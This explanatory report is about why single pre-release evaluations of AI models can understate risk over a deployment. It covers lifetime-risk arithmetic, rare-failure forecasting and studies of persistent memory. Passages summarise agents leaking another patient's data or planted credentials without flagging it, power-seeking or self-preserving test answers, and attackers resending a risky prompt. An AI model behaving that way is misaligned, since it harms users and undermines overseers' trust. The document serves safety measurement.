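# One-time evaluation of AI models and the risk that builds up over a deployment

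## What one evaluation measures and how risk adds up over a deployment

Before a company releases an AI model, it usually tests one fixed version, called a checkpoint. This is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved at some point in training. In a checkpoint evaluation, testers run one checkpoint in one setup for hundreds or thousands of trials. They count how often it does something they want to rule out, such as leaking private data or taking an unauthorised action. After release, the model may be used millions of times over many months. Specialists disagree about how much they can learn from the evaluation about this whole period of use, called the deployment lifetime.

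Safety standards define risk by the probability of harm and its severity, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The arithmetic below covers only probability, so failures that differ in severity, such as a deleted customer database and a misspelt name, need separate calculations.

### What a test holds fixed

Every trial of a checkpoint evaluation uses the same weights and, normally, the same system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation). The testers also choose which tools the model can call (such as a web browser), what its memory contains at the start, and how many trials to run.

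Some tests fix the starting point as well. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators check whether an agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, could complete a dangerous task with many steps. Complete successes are rare, so the evaluators split the task into milestones, set up the situation just before each one, and run the agent from there a few times. These tests measure how single attempts go from situations that the evaluators built themselves.

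A deployed model can change while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT on 10 January 2026 and again on 3 February. It also rewrote the personality prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January and updated the style of that model's answers on 10 February. The January adjustment to thinking time accidentally lowered the "Extended" thinking setting too, and OpenAI restored it only on 4 February. A rule of retesting after every intended change would not have caught that. ChatGPT may also switch to another available model during a conversation when a user reaches a usage limit, as OpenAI explains in *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

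The model is also only one part of what people use. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count data, software, tools, memory, human oversight and links to other systems as parts of the deployed system. In their example, an assistant for maintenance staff retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, but no component seems to have failed when engineers inspect each one alone. Pan and colleagues therefore limit any claim of reliability to an exact configuration and regard the evidence as out of date once the model, tools or documents change.

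### From one use to a lifetime

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could occur. Analysts can count it in queries, runs, hours or users. Medicine, nuclear safety and aviation each have their own conventions for counting it. The hazard is the probability of a failure in the next unit of exposure, given that none has occurred so far. Lifetime risk is the probability of at least one failure of a stated kind over the whole deployment.

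Suppose that every use has the same chance of failure, p, and that the uses are independent. One use passes safely with probability 1 − p, and n uses all pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n. The lifetime risk is what remains:

lifetime risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the probability of failure per use, p, is one in a million, a deployment of a million uses has a 63% chance of at least one failure. Such deployments would average one failure each, but some would have two or three, and 37% would have none. A tester who ran 10,000 trials of the same system would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one failure.

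The lifetime risk depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose all failures come from a single flaw, which is present with a probability of one in a million and spoils every use when present. Each use still has the same p, but the lifetime risk over a million uses is only one in a million. A shared cause like this makes at least one failure less likely but clusters the failures that do occur. When a harm takes several steps, a shared cause can instead make the harm more likely. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a two-step task in which one hidden factor decides both steps. If each step succeeds with probability r in a fresh attempt, the agent completes both with probability r, compared with r² if the steps were independent. At r = 1/100, these probabilities are one in a hundred and one in ten thousand.

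When exposure runs in continuous time, the hazard becomes a rate, h(t). IEEE's *Hazard Function* has the formal definition: h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)], where F(t) is the probability that the failure has happened by time t and f(t) is the corresponding density. The sum of the hazard over all exposure so far, in continuous time an integral, is the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of getting through without a failure is exp(−H), so

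lifetime risk = 1 − exp(−H)

This is the earlier formula with the period cut into very short slices. A system survives a slice of length dt with probability 1 − h(t)dt, and the product over all the slices tends to exp(−H). NASA's *Risk Failure Probability and Failure Rate* gives the example of a flood that happens once in a hundred years on average. Over ten years, H is 0.1 and the chance of at least one flood is 9.5%. H can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. At H = 1 the risk is 63%, as in the example of a million uses, and at H = 3 it is 95%.

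### Why lifetime risk can exceed what a test suggests

The risk over a deployment can differ from what one evaluation measures for three reasons. The deployment involves more exposure at the same hazard, the hazard can change, and the model can meet situations that the test did not contain. These reasons call for different remedies.

The simplest case is more exposure, where the chance per use is the same in deployment as in the test but there are far more uses. The formulas above are then enough to calculate the risk, provided that someone can estimate a very small p, which methods for forecasting from small tests attempt to do. Whether a change counts as more exposure depends on the unit of counting. If a product's users double, the hazard per day doubles while the hazard per query stays the same, so an analyst counting queries will see more exposure where one counting days will see a changing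 hazard.

A time-dependent hazard is one that rises or falls as exposure accumulates. It can rise even when the agent gets no better at anything. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues compare two rules for what happens after a failed attempt. Under the first, the agent returns to the beginning of the task, and its chance of completing k steps within B attempts is approximately Bp^k when success at each step is rare. Under the second, it keeps every step it has completed, and the chance is approximately (Bp)^k / k!. For example, suppose a dangerous task has four steps, the agent completes each step once in a thousand attempts, and it has a hundred attempts. Its chance of completing the task is about one in ten billion if it starts over each time and about four in a million if it keeps its progress, which is some 40,000 times as high. When the agent keeps its progress, the hazard of completion rises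 because fewer steps remain, even though its chance of completing a step on each attempt stays the same. Persistent memory, meaning records that a system keeps from earlier tasks and reads in later ones, could have a similar effect, and experiments with agents that have such memory test for it.

Inputs and surroundings in deployment can also differ from those in the test, which researchers call distribution shift. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "transport assumption" for the premise that success rates measured from prepared situations are at least as high as those in deployment, whatever has happened before. Their statistical guarantees depend on this assumption, but they note that the evaluation does not test it.

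*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) shows how much a test can miss in this way. Researchers planted four kinds of adverse condition in the surroundings of 16 models, one at a time and then together. (They call these conditions "hazards", a use unrelated to the rate defined above.) Of the ways of failing that appeared in the combined runs, 18.9% had not appeared in any of the corresponding single-condition runs. Adding up the separate losses in pass rate would still have overestimated the total damage, since they sum to 67.3 points and the joint loss was 38.2.

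More trials of the same kind help only when the problem is exposure. To learn how a hazard changes, testers need to collect observations later in the deployment or simulate them. They need different tests to cover situations the evaluation left out.

### Three systems with the same first day

Suppose three systems each have a hazard of 0.0001 a day at release. The first system's hazard stays constant. The second's grows in proportion to 1 + t/30, with t in days, so it doubles in the first month and keeps rising. The third's decays in proportion to exp(−t/30). Their cumulative risks over 365 days differ greatly.

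| Hazard over time | Hazard at day 30 | Hazard at day 365 | Cumulative hazard over the year | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0365 | about 3.6% |
| Growing as 1 + t/30 | 0.0002 | 0.0013 | 0.2585 | about 23% |
| Decaying as exp(−t/30) | 0.00004 | almost zero | 0.0030 | about 0.3% |

The growing system is about 75 times as likely to fail within the year as the decaying one. Testers could not learn this on day one, because each system's chance of failure over the first 24 hours is within 2% of one in ten thousand. To tell the growing system from the decaying one with reasonable confidence, they would need well over a hundred million one-day trials of each. With 5,000 trials, the most likely result for each of the three systems is no failures.

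A developer can tell the three systems apart more easily by tracking their failures over time than by testing them more intensively. If it ran 100,000 copies of each system, it could expect about ten failures a day from each at the start. By day 30, it could expect about twenty a day from the growing system, ten from the constant one and four from the decaying one. The difference would be visible in records of actual use within weeks, but only after the failures had occurred.

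Engineers find all three shapes in the life of ordinary hardware and call the combined pattern the bathtub curve. IEEE's *Failure Rate* explains that the failure rate falls early on as defective units drop out, then stays roughly level, and finally rises as parts wear out. Model weights do not physically wear out, so AI systems do not necessarily follow this curve, and it takes data to determine which shape fits them.

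### Time within a run and time in deployment

In this literature, "time" can mean progress through a single run or time in deployment. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. Within a run, researchers can track the hazard at each step, which *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) defines as the probability of a failure at that step given that the run has reached it. Time in deployment spans all the runs from the first day of use to the last.

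Much of the published evidence concerns the first kind of time. Analysts often summarise an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the underlying curves cannot establish that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on, as some analysts have concluded. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce the same curve, because successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. Repeated runs of the same task can narrow the possibilities, under assumptions that Zhao sets out.

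How risk changes within a run doesn't determine how it changes over a deployment. Suppose an agent does 100 runs a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, nearly all of it in the last hour of the run. If every run starts afresh, the hazard rises steeply within each run but stays at 0.0001 a day across the deployment, as in the constant system above. An agent can also be equally safe at every step of today's run and still do worse next month because it has stored bad notes in the meantime. The two timescales are harder to separate when runs have no clear end. For example, OpenAI offers developers "durable sessions" in which an agent continues its work across turns.

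### Model lifetime and system lifetime

A year is a long time for one model to stay in a product. In 2026, one long ChatGPT conversation could have passed through four models in under nine months. On 11 March, OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT and automatically continued existing conversations on newer models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had been added six days before. Custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users tailor, moved in the same way, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Later in the year, older chats ran on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI warned in *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* that outputs might differ when users continued them. By late November, the "Latest" setting meant GPT-6.2.

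The system continued after the model's lifetime in the product had ended. Pan and colleagues note that a persistent agent's future behaviour depends on task records, permissions, credentials and the effects of its past actions, all of which can outlast the model that first worked with them. A model can also outlast a system, since GPT-5.1 remained available to developers through OpenAI's API, which other software uses to call the model.

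The cumulative hazard of a system is therefore a sum over the models that serve in it. An evaluation of GPT-5.1 applies, at best, to the part of the sum that built up while GPT-5.1 was answering. A new evaluation of the successor covers the next part, but if it starts from an empty memory, it leaves out whatever the successor inherits. Software that other companies build on a model does not always switch to a newer model automatically. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail, and the company advises customers to test their applications on newer models well before the retirement date. Customers can use that testing to check the whole system, including its memory, but nobody requires them to.

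There are four views on how to judge the risk over a whole deployment. Some people extrapolate from the test before release. Others expect the risk to change while the system is in use. A third group relies on continuous monitoring after release, and a fourth on repeating the evaluation at intervals and after changes. One person can hold several of these views at once. The disputes are over whether the chance of failure rises, falls or stays level with use, how much a test without failures can prove, and how to count exposure.

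## The view that one evaluation can be extrapolated to the whole deployment

If a model's weights stay frozen and its users send the same kinds of requests as the testers did, deployment differs from the test only in the number of requests. Each request has the same chance of failure on the last day as on the first, so developers can calculate the risk of the whole period from the test. Some deployments come close to this, such as when a company downloads an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) and runs the same file for years to sort incoming letters, starting a new session for each letter.

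Developers also have a practical reason to extrapolate, because they have to decide on a release before they have any records of real use, and by the time monitoring reveals a rare failure, it may already have harmed someone. Extrapolating is hard because the scale of real use can produce failures too rare to appear in a test, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A test without failures gives only an upper limit on the risk, so researchers who want a forecast look at near misses instead.

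### Measuring near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, gives the fullest version of this approach. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a single sampled output shows a stated behaviour. Testers can estimate it by sampling many outputs or, if the behaviour is one specific sentence, calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. They can therefore assign a probability even to queries that have never visibly failed, some of which are much more likely to fail than others.

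Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. The behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as one half, so it counts the queries that bring out the behaviour routinely. The aggregate risk is the probability of seeing the behaviour at least once if the model answers each query once:

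aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the lifetime-risk formula with a separate probability for every query. It can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

All three measures depend on the riskiest queries in the deployment, most of which are missing from the test. A test of 1,000 queries will probably not include a kind that turns up once in 100,000. Jones and colleagues therefore use the riskiest queries in the test to forecast how risky such a query would be.

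### Fitting and extending the line

They begin by converting each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score spreads out the small probabilities. A p of one in a million becomes −2.63, a p of 0.03 becomes −1.25, and a p of one half becomes 0.37. The survival S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 queries, it is about 1/1,000 at the highest score and about 1/100 at the tenth highest. Jones and colleagues plot log S against ψ for the ten highest scores and fit a straight line by least squares:

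log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three distributions. One is the Gumbel distribution, whose survival function is 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)), where μ sets its location and β its spread. For high scores this is close to exp(−(ψ − μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. The theory does not determine which of the three distributions applies. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws of training, in which a model's errors shrink predictably as the amount of training increases. The straight line is therefore a reasonable guess that they have to check against data.

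To make a forecast, they need the score that one query in n exceeds. Its survival is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aψ + b

−log n = aψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

The formula printed in the paper has log n − b in the bracket, which does not follow from the equation of the line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on other models in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* and got a plus sign when they solved the equation, as here. The last step turns the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

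Suppose the fit gives a = −5 and b = −17.74. For 100 queries, log n is 4.61, ψ is −2.63 and p is exp(−13.8), or about one in a million. (With the printed sign, p would have been 99%.) The same calculation for larger deployments gives the third column of the table.

| Queries | Score of the worst query | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | −2.17 | 0.00016 | 0.2% |
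| 10,000 | −1.71 | 0.004 | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | −1.25 | 0.03 | 21% |

Every tenfold increase in queries divides −log p by the same factor, about 1.58, so Jones and colleagues call the relationship a power law. The aggregate risk in the last column assumes that this power law also holds for less risky queries. Under that assumption, the average elicitation probability is 2.4 in a million, and the formula for n equal uses gives the aggregate risk from that average. At 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one failure is seven times the worst query's probability, because many slightly less risky queries contribute. The behaviour frequency at a threshold of one half is about one query in 300 million.

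A tester who asked 1,000 of these queries once each would see no failure 99.8% of the time. Even if the tester knew the exact elicitation probabilities for 100 queries, their average would usually be at least ten times too low, because the queries that contribute most to the true average are too rare to appear in the sample. The extrapolated line is meant to account for those rare queries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

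Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. For each request, a model wrote 100,000 queries with different wording and context. They divided these into test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast for the worst query with the true value. In most of these experiments, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to score. The models, all from 2024, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, from before their final training.

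Jones and colleagues compared the straight line, which extrapolates from the riskiest test queries, with a log-normal baseline, a bell curve fitted to all of the test scores that extrapolates from typical queries. Forecasts of the risk from the worst query were off by an average factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude) with the straight line and about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude) with the baseline. The straight line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the line's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude but hardly helped the baseline. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

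Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, so an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is large. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer with a single test set does not know which group its forecast belongs to. Jones and colleagues suggest adding estimates of uncertainty as future work.

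The line was more accurate than the baseline on the other two measures. Its average error for the behaviour frequency was 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. For the aggregate risk, with 1,000 test queries, the error was 1.3 for the line and 2.5 for the baseline.

Two further experiments were closer to real use. In one, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. They correctly forecast three-quarters of the cases in which a deployment query had an elicitation probability above one half but no test query did. In the other, they generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in ordinary fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how likely the riskiest prompt was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice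 question. The average error was 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no test prompt had a probability above one half, which is when a developer would need a forecast, the gap was narrower, with average errors of 0.14 and 0.18.

### Estimating rare outputs directly

A forecast of this kind needs an elicitation probability for each test query, and plain sampling is an expensive way to get one. To see ten failures that each have a probability of one in 10,000, a tester needs about 100,000 answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, cut this cost with importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations so that it refuses less, and sample answers from that version. Each harmful answer then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to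 give it:

estimate = average of [probability under the original ÷ probability under the unsafe version], with harmless answers counted as zero

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of plain sampling, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

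The study also shows that testing one answer per question can miss harmful answers. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small open-weight models, without trying to get round their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer. After 10,000 samples per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another model judged which answers were harmful, and with this many samples its mistakes matter a great deal. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, through that error alone, mark 63% of questions as having a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues list judge errors among their limitations.

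Angell and colleagues then predicted the worst case on new queries. They had a model reword 309 of the questions 25 times each, took a random 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries as the test and treated the rest as the deployment. If F(τ) is the fraction of test queries with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. The predictions were close to the results in the larger set. This was a much easier task than Jones and colleagues' because the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test and probably contained rewordings of the same questions. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any risk above the highest in the test, so it cannot replace the straight line, but it can supply better inputs for it. Angell and colleagues present their work as a complement to the earlier method. Their method requires access to the model's weights,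 which a developer has but an outside tester often lacks, and they studied only single questions and answers.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated the probability of much rarer events, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method breaks an event into stages and multiplies the chances of reaching each stage from the one before, so six stages with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a million. They tested it on very small models of one, two and four layers, where they could check the answers. The best method depended on how they scored errors. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method was more accurate than the strongest alternative in two of the three models and nearly tied in the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the alternative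 could score better because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that an auditor worried about catastrophes may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

Schwarzer and Niekum are less comfortable relying on such a bias and would rather have an accurate forecast with a margin added deliberately. They show that the straight-line forecast tends to be too high when the tail is straight. The highest query in a test is on average rarer than its rank suggests, so risk seems to climb faster with rarity than it does. This may partly explain why only 34% of the original forecasts were underestimates. The size of the bias depends on how many points are fitted, how far the forecast reaches and the shape of the tail, so a developer cannot treat it as a fixed safety margin.

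### Asking the same thing many times

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts the stress testing of electronics into a much simpler method. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly, counts the failures and multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of queries. Broadwater took 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five for each of 18 kinds of risk, and ran them on four models. Each prompt got 100 answers with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero, and fewer at higher temperatures. At the prices of the time, testing 225 prompts would have cost about $0.95 per model with 50 answers per prompt, and $0.06 with three.

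Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B scored almost the same, 0.978 and 0.989, in a short test with three answers per prompt. With repeated sampling, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%, or about 19,500 and 7,820 expected failures per 100,000 queries.

These numbers apply to a deployment in which every query resembles the benchmark's prompts, and most users do not send prompts like these. They also count incoherent answers and answers that avoid a harmful request without clearly refusing it. If only harmful answers are counted, the totals fall to 5,361 and 1,262. The number of samples per prompt cannot explain the contrast with the short test, because three answers per prompt give the same failure rate on average as a hundred, only with more noise. Under the study's own scoring, the long test's results would translate into scores of about 0.88 and 0.92, so much of the difference must have another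 cause.

Repeating prompts shows which ones fail occasionally and which fail every time, and it makes the estimated failure rate more precise. Multiplying that rate by the number of queries gives the expected number of failures, provided the rate stays the same. Broadwater describes this calculation as assuming independent answers, but it doesn't need that assumption.

### When the tail is out of sight

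A line fitted to ten points can be wrong by chance. If another sample in the worked example had given the same risk at 1,000 queries but a slope of −4 or −6, the forecast at 100,000 queries would have been 0.06 or 0.02 instead of 0.03. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast is sensitive in this way and that a test may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line holds.

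A larger error arises when the deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a type that makes up one in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the other prompts, even if it fits them well. Tails can also curve upwards, so risk rises faster than any straight line through the test results.

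Schwarzer and Niekum tested whether this happens with real prompts, using messages marked as toxic from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen as an illustration, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. The method is designed for test and deployment prompts that come from the same source, and it failed even though they had met this condition by dividing the prompts at random. This is the strongest evidence against treating the 34% figure as typical, though it concerns one behaviour and one collection of prompts.

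Their remedy is to fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error, so that its riskiest queries fall on the line. In an artificial game in which users try to extract a password, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, where they used training that changes the model as little as possible, the factor was 3.2. The training requires scores for sets of queries as large as the deployment it simulates, so it would mainly help a developer who has to make many forecasts of the same kind.

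Jones and colleagues never checked their forecasts on deployments more than three orders of magnitude larger than the test, since doing so at full scale would have been too expensive. They argue that going to billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice as far as their longest forecasts. Each further order of magnitude also adds kinds of query that a 1,000-query test would not contain.

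### When inputs, users or the system change

The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they did not study shifts between the two. They suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, which may be representative enough for many risks, but note that a trial cannot capture changes over time. In the password game, when Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployment from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still differ by any amount in their worst query, if the deployment is large enough.

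Small changes in wording can matter as much as a new population of users. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand, although the first estimate is very uncertain because it is so small. A test has to sample the ways people phrase a request as well as the requests.

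Users who learn from their results are harder to account for, because the calculation treats each query as a new random draw, while these users can resend a promising one. In the worked example, the riskiest of 100,000 queries succeeds 3% of the time. An attacker who found it and sent it 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse experiments to attackers who do not adapt, and they name adaptation as an open problem. Developers could search for the worst queries themselves, as attackers do, but Jones and colleagues argue that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. They propose weighing the search results together with the extrapolated estimates.

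The elicitation probability is also defined for a query and a fixed state of the system, so a test that starts an agent with persistent memory from an empty memory samples only the first of many states. Broadwater says that the stress-testing results do not model long-term drift, adapting users, correlated failures or agent memory. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter account of the work, likewise treats every answer as an independent trial, with no degradation over time and no memory.

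Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to forecast after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among real queries, refit the line as new queries arrive and estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. This would update the forecast as users' queries change and show whether the test had reached the tail. Each new forecast would still depend on the system not changing afterward.

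## The view that the risk changes while the system is in use

A model's behaviour can change during a deployment even if its weights stay fixed, because its answers also depend on its input. That input can include earlier messages in the conversation, notes from past tasks and files the model wrote itself. This material, called the system's state, grows with use, so a test that begins with an empty memory and a new conversation covers only the start of a deployment.

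In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "temporal integrity" to mean that a system stays safe across sessions, memory updates and changes in its inputs. They argue that risk can accumulate in ways that a test at a single moment will miss. The article is a perspective piece, and its graph of accumulating risk illustrates a hypothesis. There are now measurements of this risk, at least for persistent memory.

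### Separating the effect of memory from the effect of time

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep a memory across many unrelated tasks, with no attacker involved. In one of its examples, an office assistant at a medical practice stores notes about a patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication. The assistant retrieves the first patient's notes because they resemble the question, and includes details from them in its reply. No single memory operation failed. The same question would have been harmless on the assistant's first day, because there were no notes to retrieve.

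Counting violations over time, the obvious way to look for this effect, can mislead. The researchers ran an email agent on the mailbox of one employee of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. The 1,867 emails run from January 2000 to August 2001, when the volume of email surged and the topics became more sensitive. Violations accumulated both for the agent with memory and for an agent without it. The trend came partly from the emails, but an analyst who had watched only the agent with memory could have blamed memory for it.

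Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore kept the questions fixed and varied only the memory. They emptied the agent's memory, replayed the first ℓ messages of a stream and took a read-only snapshot of the memory. They gave the agent the same 40 test messages, called probes, each time. Because the snapshot was read-only, the probes could not become memories. The researchers repeated this at intervals of 200 messages and also gave every probe to the same model with no memory.

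They counted a violation as memory-induced if the answer with memory was unsafe, the matching answer without memory was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved. If U is 1 for a memory-induced violation and 0 otherwise, the rate for memory design a after ℓ messages is

q_a(ℓ) = average of U_a(x, ℓ) over all probes x

The two agents are identical when memory is empty, so the rate starts at zero, apart from random variation. Any design that ever causes harm through memory must therefore show some rise, and the important question is whether the rise continues. The rate also counts the violations that memory adds without subtracting those it prevents.

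### How the rate changed as memory grew

The team tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two synthetic streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. On the synthetic streams, rates rose to about 0.3 to 0.5 for the designs that search widely through old material. Rates for short-term memory, which keeps only the most recent messages, stayed roughly flat, often at 0.1 to 0.2. The rates on Enron were lower, between 0.05 and 0.15, but they showed the same upward trend, and the designs ranked in the same order.

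The probes were chosen for difficulty. Each was an ordinary message on which at least one design had already produced a violation in a pilot run, so these figures do not mean that an office assistant mishandles a third of its messages. Al-Tawaha and colleagues say the results show how the violation rate on those probes changes with memory, not how often violations occur in deployment. Randomly sampled messages showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The selection could also have made the rise steeper if the pilot used well-filled memories, because it would then have picked out probes that fail when memory is full.

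The measured rates are also too high because the automated judge, a language model, was too strict. When human annotators checked 855 pairs of answers, they confirmed 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations that the automated procedure had counted, and found none that it had missed. They confirmed 62% of the violations for the medical practice but only 29% for the registrar. If those shares held throughout, a measured rate of 0.4 would correspond to about 0.25 for the medical practice and 0.12 for the registrar.

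Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors raise the whole curve evenly and cannot create a trend, because none of its weaknesses depends on the amount of memory. This is doubtful for one kind of error. In 26 of the 159 disagreements, the judge mistook a person's own data for a leak of someone else's. The judge can make that mistake only if the person's data is already in memory, which becomes more likely as the memory fills.

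The annotators' labels do, however, show that memory adds more harm than it prevents. The annotators found 83 unsafe answers among the 855 given without memory and 177 among the 855 given with it.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why short-term memory behaves differently. Suppose one stored message in 1,000 is dangerously similar to a particular question. The chance that a memory of ℓ messages contains at least one such message is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^ℓ, which is 18% after 200 messages, 63% after 1,000 and 98% after 4,000. A buffer holding only the last 20 messages contains one about 2% of the time, however long the agent has been running. The violation rate is lower than these figures because the agent must also retrieve the message and misuse it. The rate must also level off eventually, because the chance that a dangerous message is present cannot exceed 100%.

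Summaries can create problems that no stored message contained. In one case, an agent's memory condensed two emails offering severance of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Al-Tawaha and colleagues conclude that wide retrieval and frequent summarising are both associated with higher rates, but the evidence for summarising is weaker. One of the designs whose rates rise steeply returns stored messages word for word. Another, which the researchers cite as an example of summarising, mostly retrieves original messages, according to their own scoring.

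The researchers also checked whether the order of the messages mattered. Shuffling them in blocks of 50 largely preserved the rise. Shuffling every message individually did not remove it, although it greatly reduced the rate for a design that organises memories in a tree. The amount of accumulated content therefore seems to matter more than its order, so testers do not have to reproduce the exact history of a deployment to see the effect.

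### Agents that act on a computer

The second set of experiments used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms on which an agent works inside the user's computing environment, with access to files, a command line and outside services. The agent's memory is stored in plain text files that it reads and writes directly. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an agent that writes itself a note on how to run a routine check. When the user later asks for the check, the agent follows the note and exposes a password or other credential in the process.

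In each of 20 such tasks, the researchers kept the stored note the same and varied only the amount of other material in memory, using 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process) of harmless developer conversations. They had planted unique strings as credentials and recorded a violation if one of those strings appeared in the agent's answer, a file it wrote or the log of its tool calls. This method did not require a judge, so the errors described above could not arise.

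Violations became more frequent as memory grew in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw. With 20 tasks, those rates mean two and six failures, so the difference between the platforms could easily be chance. The increase across all seven combinations is less likely to be chance. No agent pointed out that its actions were unsafe.

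Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer two explanations. A longer memory may dilute the agent's attention to safety instructions, and routine talk about configuration files may make handling credentials seem normal. The experiment cannot separate these effects, because as the added material grew longer, it also contained more of this talk. Adding equally long text about gardening would be one way to separate them.

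### A warning before the answer

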